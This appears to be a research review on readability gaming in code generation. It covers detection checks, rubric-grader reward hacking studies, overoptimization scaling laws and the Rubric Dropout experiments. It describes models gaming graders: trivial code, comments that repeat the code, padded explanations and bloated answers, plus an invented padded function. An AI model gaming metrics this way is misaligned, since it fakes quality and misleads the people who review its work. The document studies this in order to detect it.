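# Detecting code that scores as readable without being clearer: held-out comprehension checks, rotating metrics and paired reviews

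## What readability gaming is and how it can be checked

Code readability is how easily a person can read a piece of code. It matters because programmers spend so much of their day reading code. Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2025), in *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models*, surveyed 118 practitioners, and 65% reported spending more than half their time reading code. Language models now write a large share of new code, but people still have to review, fix and build on it.

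Asking people about every piece of code would be slow and expensive, so tool makers and researchers mostly rely on readability metrics, which are numbers that a program computes from the code alone as a stand-in for a reader's judgement. A generator (the model or agent that writes the code) can raise a metric by improving comprehensibility, which is how easily a person can build a correct idea of what the code does. Readability gaming is when the generator raises the metric by changing the features used to calculate it, without improving comprehensibility. Gaming doesn't have to be intentional. A model that adds comments everywhere because comments scored well in training is gaming the metric, even if nothing in the model represents the metric.

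Readable code can be hard to understand even when nobody has gamed a metric. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four short lines that fetch a cookie and attach it to a web request. The names are clear, and the code would score well on every readability metric. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie may return nothing or throw an error.

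### The metrics, and a function that games them

Five kinds of metric come up most often:

- Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, in practice one plus the number of decision points.
- Cognitive Complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, adds a point for each break in the straight flow of the code, such as a loop or a condition, and further points for nesting.
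- The Maintainability Index combines cyclomatic complexity, lines of code and Halstead volume (a measure of size that counts operators and operands) into one score; some versions add a bonus for comments.
- Comment density is the share of lines that are comments.
- Learned readability models are classifiers that researchers fit to human ratings of code snippets, using features such as line length, indentation and naming.

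Here is an invented function that prices a parcel.

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    if weight <= 0:
        return None
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 12
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

The next version returns the same result for every input.

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    # Check the weight
    if weight <= 0:
        return None
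    # Process the weight
    return process_weight(weight, express)

def process_weight(weight, express):
    # Set the cost
    cost = 5
    # Check the weight
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 12
    # Finalize the cost
    return finalize_cost(cost, express)

def finalize_cost(cost, express):
    # Check express
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    # Return the cost
    return cost
```

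| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, highest in any function | 4 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, sum over functions | 4 | 6 |
| Cognitive Complexity, highest in any function | 3 | 1 |
| Cognitive Complexity, sum over functions | 3 | 3 |
| Comment density | 0% | 35% |
| Lines of code without comments | 9 | 13 |

The second version scores clearly better on the per-function figures, which are the ones that automatic rules usually limit. The Maintainability Index, computed function by function, also rises because every function is shorter and has fewer branches. But to find the price of a 12-kilogram express parcel (24), a reader now has to follow two calls, past seven comments that repeat the code beside them. Splitting a function is often good practice, and it helps when each part does something that a reader can name and then forget about. The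 names "process" and "finalize" don't describe anything that specific, and none of the first four metrics depends on what a name means.

### How closely metrics follow understanding

Gaming would matter less if the common metrics closely tracked comprehension, because a generator could then hardly improve its score without making the code easier to understand. Scalabrino and colleagues ran the largest test of this relationship. They took 50 Java methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known systems and gave up to eight each to 63 participants (13 professional developers and 50 students), which produced 444 evaluations. Participants could look up anything they liked. Once they pressed a button to say they understood a method, it disappeared and they answered three questions: what an identifier meant, what an internal call was for, and why the code used some outside component.

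Scalabrino and colleagues started from 121 metrics, covering the code, its documentation and the developer's experience, and dropped those that nearly duplicated another. Of the 73 left, 51 showed no correlation above 0.1 in size with any of the measures of understanding. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size on Kendall's scale, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. For one of the two metrics at that level, the correlation was the opposite of what would be expected, as methods with more coherent wording drew fewer correct answers. The researchers then combined metrics in machine-learning models, which did somewhat better, but the best model for actual understanding still misclassified a third of the cases.

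The data were noisy. Each method had only about nine readings, and scores varied slightly more between readers of one method than between methods for one reader, so even a perfect metric of the code would have shown only a modest correlation. This weakens the evidence against the metrics but doesn't show that they work. Another result from the same experiment may matter more for designing checks. In about a fifth of the evaluations, participants said they understood the method and then answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so asking people whether the code was clear would have missed all of these cases.

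Cognitive Complexity, which was not among the 121, does better. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled ten earlier experiments, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. Higher Cognitive Complexity correlated with longer reading times (0.54) and lower ratings of understandability (−0.29). Its correlation with correct answers was weak (−0.13), and individual studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57. The correlation with a measure combining time and correctness was 0.40. The most likely explanation, which Muñoz Barón and colleagues also favor, is that people spend longer on a hard snippet until they get it right.

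These figures are not directly comparable with the much weaker 0.16 from the earlier study. The meta-analysis averaged over all readers of a snippet before correlating, which removes the differences between people, and it converted most of its coefficients to another scale. A correlation of 0.54 also leaves about 70% of the variation in reading time unexplained.

One of those causes could be length. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"*, measured 604,000 methods from 49 open-source projects in five languages. Length in lines correlated strongly with nearly every metric they computed, including cyclomatic complexity (0.71) and Halstead volume (0.83), in values they label Pearson r². They tested no readers and assumed that code which survived review in a serious project was understood by somebody, so the study can't show that length makes code hard to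 understand. It does show that several metrics with different names largely measure the same thing. Cognitive Complexity was not in the set, but it also adds up points over a whole method, so some of that 0.54 may come from longer snippets taking longer to read. *Back to the Future* (2026), a study of readability features in language models, draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, that a line count often does as well as cyclomatic complexity or better.

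Chin and Holmes found that methods with comments are longer and more complex than methods without, and usually more complex even at equal length. Programmers put comments where the code is difficult. Chin and Holmes suggest automatic rules that allow a longer method if it has comments, so that a developer must either explain the method or shorten it. Such a rule may well help a human author who wants to be understood, but the second parcel function satisfies it without explaining anything.

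Most of this evidence comes from code that nobody had tuned to a metric. In such code, low complexity scores and clarity often both result from the author understanding the problem. Optimizing for the metric can lower the score without that understanding, so correlations from ordinary code probably overstate how well a metric indicates clarity once a generator has adapted to it.

### Three routes to a fitted metric

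Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a model to learn to game a readability metric. The model writes many solutions, a grader scores each one, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring solutions more likely. The model then tends to write that kind of code even when nobody computes the metric. If the reward depends only on one automatic quality score, the easiest way to get a high reward may be to write almost nothing, since a nearly empty function has no branches and no style violations. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, reports trained models that ended up producing trivial code this way.

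The second route is best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged model writes n candidates and a ranking program keeps the one with the best score. The pressure is milder because the model would produce code that scores this well about once in n tries anyway. Kadam compared techniques on four models at equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen calls. The best-of-n ranker relied heavily on a static analyzer, a tool that flags problems without running the code. On measures the ranker did not optimize, best-of-n matched or beat prompting, planning, self-refinement, a reviewer agent and retrieval in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons. Selecting on a metric is therefore not the same as gaming it, but on two of the models the selected code passed fewer hidden tests as the number of samples grew.

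Learned readability models are open to the same kind of selection. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, built one that at best agreed with human labels on 77.5% of snippets. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring output from five language models and compared it with human code. The human code scored higher in 267 of 1,000 sampled pairs. In those cases, annotators' most common complaints about the model-written code included excessive complexity (48 times) and redundant comments (24 times, against 3 for human code). But the annotators marked faults only in the lower-scoring snippet of each pair, so the study has no count of faults in the model-written snippets that scored higher, where gaming would appear.

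In the third route, an agent revises its code until a tool reports no more problems. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues describe how Atlassian's coding agent HULA feeds the output of compilers and linters (style checkers) back to the model until the code passes. Such a loop optimizes one particular piece of code, and the agent can stop as soon as the code meets a set threshold. In Kadam's comparison, the analyzer loop beat best-of-n only on the issue counts from its own analyzer, while a language model acting as judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. This is the pattern that gaming would produce, but the judge was not a person, and such judges have biases, for example about length. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a similar case in which GPT-4o removed "code smells", the patterns that analyzers flag as poor design, but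 made the code less readable.

Faulty feedback can also make good code worse. In *COBALT* (2026), a study of multi-turn code generation, researchers gave models faulty test cases as feedback, and even recent models changed correct programs to satisfy them. The experiment tested correctness, but a bad readability threshold could plausibly lead models to make a clear function harder to understand.

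Researchers still set fixed readability targets of this sort. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) define readable code as code with high comment density, good naming and low cyclomatic complexity, and push models toward all three without retraining them. They feed a model pairs of snippets that differ on one target and use the differences in its internal activations to extract a direction for that target. They keep the three directions at right angles to limit interference, then add them to the model's activations at an adjustable strength while it runs.

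Gao and colleagues measure success by the model's own probabilities. They check how likely the steered model is to answer, for example, that a well-commented snippet has high comment density, and what probability it assigns to readable snippets relative to unreadable ones. No person read any output. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about code, their test of correctness, falls as the steering gets stronger, though the loss stayed below 1% on each of three models at settings they selected. In one of their example pairs, the "high" example is a one-line function that reverses the words of a sentence, plus a comment that paraphrases the line. The method may well produce clearer code, but this experiment would give the same result if it didn't.

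### The checks and the condition they share

Detecting gaming requires two scores for the same generator. The generator is optimized for the first, the proxy score. The second, the reference score (called the "gold" score in some papers), comes from people or a stronger grader and plays no part in the optimization. If the proxy score rises while the reference score stays flat or drops, the metric is being gamed, provided that the check used enough readers and enough code to detect an improvement. Three kinds of check can supply the reference score.

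Comprehension tasks directly test whether people understand the generator's code, for example by asking them to predict a sample's output or find a fault in it. Comparing results on code from before and after the optimization is the most direct test for gaming as defined. However, it is expensive, and some tasks measure understanding much more reliably than others.

Undisclosed and rotated measures take less effort. An undisclosed measure is a quality measure hidden from both the generator and the people tuning it. Rotation means changing which measures or criteria count, on a schedule or at random, so that the generator never has one fixed target for long. A hidden measure is useful only if it responds to something the visible one doesn't. If the visible metric is cyclomatic complexity and the hidden one is Halstead volume, chopping functions into short pieces will improve both per-function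 scores, because both follow length, even if no reader would notice an improvement.

In a paired review, a reviewer sees two versions of the same code, without knowing where either came from, and chooses the better one. Both versions do the same job, so the difficulty of the task doesn't affect the comparison. The reviewer's choice is still an impression, which may not reflect comprehension, as with the participants who wrongly believed they had understood a Java method.

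All of these checks work only if they are held out, meaning that their results don't influence training, prompting or selection. Keeping a score out of the reward function is not enough. If a team tests readers on code from several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) and ships the checkpoint whose code the readers understood best, the reader test has become the ranker in a best-of-n selection. Results also leak when someone rewrites the prompt to suit the reviewers' remarks. A single choice between two checkpoints leaks at most one bit of information, but the leak grows with every repetition. A rotated measure is not held out while it counts toward the reward. Once results feed back into the optimization, the check becomes another proxy score, and detecting whether the generator games it requires a new check.

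## How fast a model learns a fixed grader

The best measurements of how quickly a model adapts to a fixed grader come from training on medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer these questions, and another model graded the answers against rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as "lists at least three symptoms". The grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Reward hacking means raising such a reward without getting better at the task, and readability gaming is one example.

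The main experiment trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, using a weak and a strong grader in each of two fields, medicine and science. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel was three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and its scores were never used in training. It graded answers from each checkpoint against the same rubrics as the training grader, so any gap between the training grader's score (the proxy score) and the panel's (the reference score) came from how the graders applied the criteria.

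### The exploitation rate

Some of that gap exists before training starts, since a weak grader also makes mistakes on the original model's answers. To isolate what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training grader credits now and did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

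exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented case, with one generated function and six criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, last checkpoint | Grader, now | Panel members who credit it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening comment states what the function returns | 3 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Each name says what its value stands for | 5 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
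| Comments give reasons | 4 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| No function exceeds 20 lines | 4 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Invalid input raises a clear error | 2 | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| No logic appears twice | 2 | no | no | 0 of 3 |

The training grader newly credits four criteria with a total weight of 14, raising its score from 4/20 to 18/20. All three panel members reject two of these criteria, with a combined weight of 9, so the exploitation rate is 9/14, or 64%. The criterion about invalid input doesn't count as exploited because one panel member accepted it. The panel's score is 7/20, counting only criteria that all three members credit. The real calculation sums over 300 test questions in each field.

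Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% at the first measurement to 65% at the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak grader's own score kept rising, but the panel's medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong grader, the grader's score and the panel's score rose together, and the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models did no better with the weak grader. The exploitation rates for versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

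HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, served as an independent check. The original model scored 0.214. With the weak grader, training raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper's text gives a quarter). With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

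A full run took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, so step 200 came roughly 15 hours in. By then the weak grader had scored about 400,000 answers. Training against it had been useful until then, producing almost 90% of the HealthBench gain that the strong grader had produced by the same step. But the weak grader's own score looked the same before and after the peak.

The rise in the exploitation rate is easier to interpret than its level, but inconsistent grading could explain part of the climb from 39% to 65%. A grader that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will newly credit some of them at every checkpoint, even if the model hasn't changed. Once real improvement slows, these credits make up a larger share of the new ones. The divergence between the two scores is stronger evidence, because random inconsistencies would mostly cancel out in the scores. Each setting had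 only one run, so nobody knows how much the training step of the peak would vary if it were repeated.

The panel is also made up of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements per field. They scored agreement from 0 to 100, giving passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Because the strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the 15–28% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders.

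The weak and strong graders differed by only four to six points on ordinary answers, but during training the weak one wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. A readability metric that agrees fairly well with people on existing code could fail in the same way when a model is trained against it.

### How the graders failed

Across the four runs, the training graders credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe why the grader credited each one, and sorted the descriptions into three types. The code examples here are invented.

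- *Partial satisfaction* (36%): the criterion asks for several things and the grader accepts some of them. A comment must give the unit and the permitted range, and it gives only the unit.
- *Implicit content treated as explicit* (35%): the grader fills in something the answer never states. A comment must explain why two calls come in a certain order, and the grader passes code without the explanation because the reason seems obvious.
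- *Imprecise matching* (29%): the grader accepts something on the right topic. A name must say what a function does, and `process_weight` passes because the function has to do with weight.

These shares barely changed during training, and they barely differed between fields or between the weak and strong graders. The models were making more errors of the same kinds. If that also holds for code, a careful review of early samples would reveal most of the ways a grader will fail later, but it would be less useful for predicting how often.

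### A cheaper warning signal

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure, the self-internalization gap, that needs only the model being trained. They sample ten answers to each test question with the rubric in the model's prompt. Then they compute the probability the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric, and average the difference per token (a word or piece of a word). Early in training, answers written with the rubric are fairly improbable without it. As the model learns the rubric, the two probabilities move closer together.

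Under both weak graders, the gap stopped closing in mid-training and then leveled off or widened again. In all four runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlation between the two curves was between 0.91 and 0.97. For the three model sizes trained with the weak medical grader, choosing the checkpoint by the gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when choosing by the training grader. Both losses are small because the panel's score fell only a little after its peak, so the practical benefit here was mostly being able to stop training earlier.

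The signal works because a model scores much higher on the rubric when the rubric is in its prompt (0.75 to 0.83 on the panel's medical score) than it ever did without it, even after training (at most 0.38). A team could try the same with code by putting its style guide in the prompt. But the signal can only track the rubric. Under the strong graders, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the models had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

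### What the criteria leave out

To find those losses, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those from the end of the medical run under the strong grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same three models without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers about one point higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), overall quality (1.02) and especially conciseness (2.91). The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics' weighting may explain these changes. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, so adding material was nearly always the safer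 way to gain points.

The instructions for the judges without the rubric somewhat favored the original model. They named five qualities to rate, asked for special attention to factual errors, and specified that a long list with mistakes should score below a short accurate answer. No person made the comparison. The size of the reversal also depended on the questions. On HealthBench questions, judges with and without a rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the main set, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, which may have made the reversal smaller, but the questions also differ.

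For code, this second problem matters more than grading errors. A program that computes cyclomatic complexity or comment density always applies its rule correctly. Its exploitation rate would be zero even if the generator gamed it completely, because a better checker of the same rule would award the same points. Splitting up the parcel function, for example, really does reduce the number of branches per function. Grading errors matter only when the metric is a learned readability model or a language model acting as judge. With either kind of metric, a check that uses the same criteria will miss whatever those criteria omit, so at least some reviewers should judge the code without seeing the criteria.

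*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of omitting a criterion from a grader, in a setting where a program can compute the true score exactly. The model being trained explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided it. One flawed grader checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but ignored superfluous ones. After 150 training steps, that grader's score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87. One typical late explanation cited eight features when only three had decided the outcome. The word count stayed unremarkable, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding. Comments that repeat the code are a similar kind of padding, and a metric that counts comments can't distinguish them from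 useful ones.

A grader's error rate did not predict how much harm it did in training. Another flawed grader checked only whether the decision was right, and it did no better than chance at comparing two explanations. The grader that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation in only 21% of comparisons. Yet training on the decision-only grader left the true score at 0.71, because the model soon got full marks on everything and had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The more accurate grader did more damage because its errors consistently rewarded something the model could learn to do. Arunkumar and colleagues found harm from the padding-blind grader in all ten of their repeat runs, although the size of the harm varied too much to give a general figure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related test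 bed that adds known biases to a rubric grader to study how they trigger reward hacking in open-ended answers.

### Measuring optimization pressure

A training step can be large or small, so "step 200" means little outside one setup. Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behavior has moved from the original's. To calculate it, they divide the probability that the trained model writes a given output by the probability that the original writes it, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's outputs. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

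Suppose a model writes short functions 10% of the time and long ones 90% of the time, and training reverses the proportions. Counting only this choice, the divergence is 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.8 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 candidates and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to fit a law to the rise and fall of the true score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of people. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, and they then optimized a language model against those. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed

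best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's errors pull it down. Both depend on the grader's size and training data. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

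Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that a larger language model's true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

KL divergence is only useful for comparing runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, because a model can drift in many ways unrelated to the reward. A team therefore can't take a KL limit that was safe for best-of-n and apply it to a reinforcement learning run.

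Methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate grader, follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to three such methods on a summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models allowed to move far from the original model performed best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

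### Why more training comparisons help so little

An obvious response to a grader that wears out is to train it on more human judgements. Gao and colleagues saw little improvement over chance below about 2,000 comparisons and steady gains above that, but found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

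σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, K is the limit on KL divergence, and σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers. The factor p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.

This bound combines two limits. If quality follows a normal distribution and the original model's choice of answers is independent of it, a shift of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so finding a slightly better best answer takes many times more comparisons.

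If p = 1 and K is so large that only the data matter, the bound is 3.90σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with 1,000,000, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise it by only about 38%. The higher bound also requires a K of at least 14.5 nats, which best-of-n sampling would reach only with around five million candidates. For the best of 16, K is the tighter limit and keeps the bound at 1.9σ however many comparisons a team collects, though a better grader may get closer to it.

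The derivation treats the quality of each answer as independent of all others, but real graders generalize and might need only a few hundred examples to learn that comments repeating the code are useless. The exact ceilings are therefore not a forecast for any real grader, but experiments support the shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues trained graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a large reward model instead of people. For the smallest grader, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57% for M itself. Plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the data establish that returns shrink very quickly, but the precise formula is less certain.

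All of these comparisons train the grader, so they can't serve as held-out audits. If a grader has already learned from 100,000 comparisons and a team can collect 1,000 more, training the grader on them raises the data part of the bound by 0.04% (again with p = 1). If the team instead holds them out to compare code from two checkpoints, it can estimate how often people prefer the newer code to within about three percentage points. When a grader already has plenty of data, another human judgement is usually more useful in a held-out check than in training.

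### What is known for code

It appears that no one tracked both a code-quality reward and human judgement across the checkpoints of a training run in 2025 or 2026. Only 15 of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review measured a quality other than the one they targeted.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding quality alone produced trivial code, so they averaged the quality reward with the share of unit tests passed. They reported code that did better on both. But they judged maintainability in the final evaluation with the same tool that had supplied the reward, a checker for type annotations and similar faults. Training would raise scores on that tool whether or not the code became clearer. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns (2025) comes closer to the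 needed design by comparing a model trained on a code-quality score with a control trained without it.

Kadam's experiment gives results from before and after training, but not during it. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for code that passed its tests and had no issues flagged by static analysis. The table gives maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, found by analyzers like those in the reward, and a length-corrected rating from 1 to 5 by a separate language model. The trained models also picked the best of four candidates, so the last two rows differ only in training.

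| | Gemma 4 31B: issues | Rating | Gemma 4 26B: issues | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 3.74 | 28.9 | 3.96 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 20.7 | 4.27 |
| Training, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 14.0 | 4.44 |

Best-of-four selection removed seven or eight issues per 1,000 lines, and the rating rose by 0.74 on one model and 0.31 on the other. Training removed another six or seven, but the rating rose by only 0.03 and 0.17. Two human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher than code from best-of-four alone, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The proxy score may be starting to diverge from the reference score, or there may be a ceiling effect, since ratings near 4.5 out of 5 leave little room to improve. The human sample was also too small to rule out a gain of a third of a point. The measurements come only from the end of training, so they can't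 show whether human ratings had peaked earlier and were already falling.

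## Changing the criteria during training: the Rubric Dropout experiments

A model can learn the weaknesses of a fixed grader within a few hundred training steps, partly because the same shortcut earns a reward at every step. Rotating the criteria makes that reward less reliable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions in prose, so their results may not carry over to readable code.

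### How the method works

Rubric Dropout changes one line of an ordinary training setup. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in these experiments), and a grader marks every criterion in the rubric. The training program then ignores a random share f of the criteria for that step, always keeping at least three. An answer's reward is

reward = Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the grader credits it and 0 if not. The mask mₖ is 1 if the program keeps the criterion at this step and 0 if it drops it. The program draws a new mask at every step, but evaluation always uses the full rubric. The grader still marks all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra grading calls.

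This invented example has two versions of a function and drops half of the criteria. Version A is full of comments that repeat the code, and a lenient grader accepts them. Version B is better written but has no comments.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | Kept at step 1 | Kept at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening comment states what the function returns | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Each name says what its value stands for | 5 | no | yes | no | yes |
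| Comments give reasons | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| No function exceeds 20 lines | 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invalid input raises a clear error | 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| No logic appears twice | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |

On the full rubric, A scores 11/20 and B scores 13/20. At step 1, A scores 7/9 and B scores 2/9, so training reinforces the empty comments. At step 2, A scores 4/11 and B scores 11/11. When the program drops three of the six criteria at random, it drops both comment criteria in 20% of steps, and the comments earn no points in those steps.

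All answers to a question share one mask within a step. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers within a group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers had separate masks, the comparison would partly depend on which criteria each drew. Sharing the mask also gives every answer's reward the same denominator, which cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

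Averaged over many masks, dropout multiplies an answer's lead over its group by 1 − f. GRPO's rescaling removes that factor, so the remaining effect of dropout is noise. Before the rescaling, the noise has variance f(1 − f)Σwₖ²δₖ², where δₖ is the difference between the answer's mark on criterion k and the group's average mark. A lead that rests on one criterion of weight 4 therefore has four times the variance of an equal lead spread over four criteria of weight 1. Noise slows learning, so the model should pick up narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, dropout should delay gaming without preventing it, because a shortcut still raises the reward on average.

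### Training with a fixed rubric

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using rubrics that averaged about 30 criteria per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions it had not trained on, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions, and the science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA. None of the test criteria appeared in the training rubrics for either field.

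The reference score came from Claude's marks. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. That was affordable for a test every 20 steps, but not for marking every answer in training.

With a fixed rubric, the 8B model's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The proxy score on the same test kept climbing, to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell much more, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the fall.

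A constant bias in Claude's grading could shift the reference score up or down, but it couldn't make the score fall while the proxy score rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could, for example if Claude marked down answers with headers more than their content deserved. No human experts graded these answers, so the experiment can't rule this out.

### What dropout achieved

The table shows the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

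| Model | Medicine: fixed | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: fixed | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. In science at 8B, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the fixed rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped and 16.4 points with half dropped, so dropping half prevented about a quarter of the decline. With half dropped, the model still finished near 53%, far below the fixed rubric's peak of 67.5%. A team that can measure the reference score would therefore gain much more by stopping near step 200. Dropout is more useful when nobody knows where the peak is. Its advantage over the fixed rubric persisted in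 runs extended from about 1.3 to two full passes through the training data.

The medical gains may be due to chance. At 1.7B, dropping half of the criteria made no difference. At 8B, dropping 60% scored 27.7%, slightly worse than the fixed rubric, probably because the few remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points, came at 4B with half of the criteria dropped, but when Yang and colleagues repeated that run, it scored 23.1%, level with the fixed rubric. This was the only ordinary dropout setting they ran twice, and the two runs differed by more than any of the medical gains. The 8B science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points are harder to attribute to chance, although each comes from a single run.

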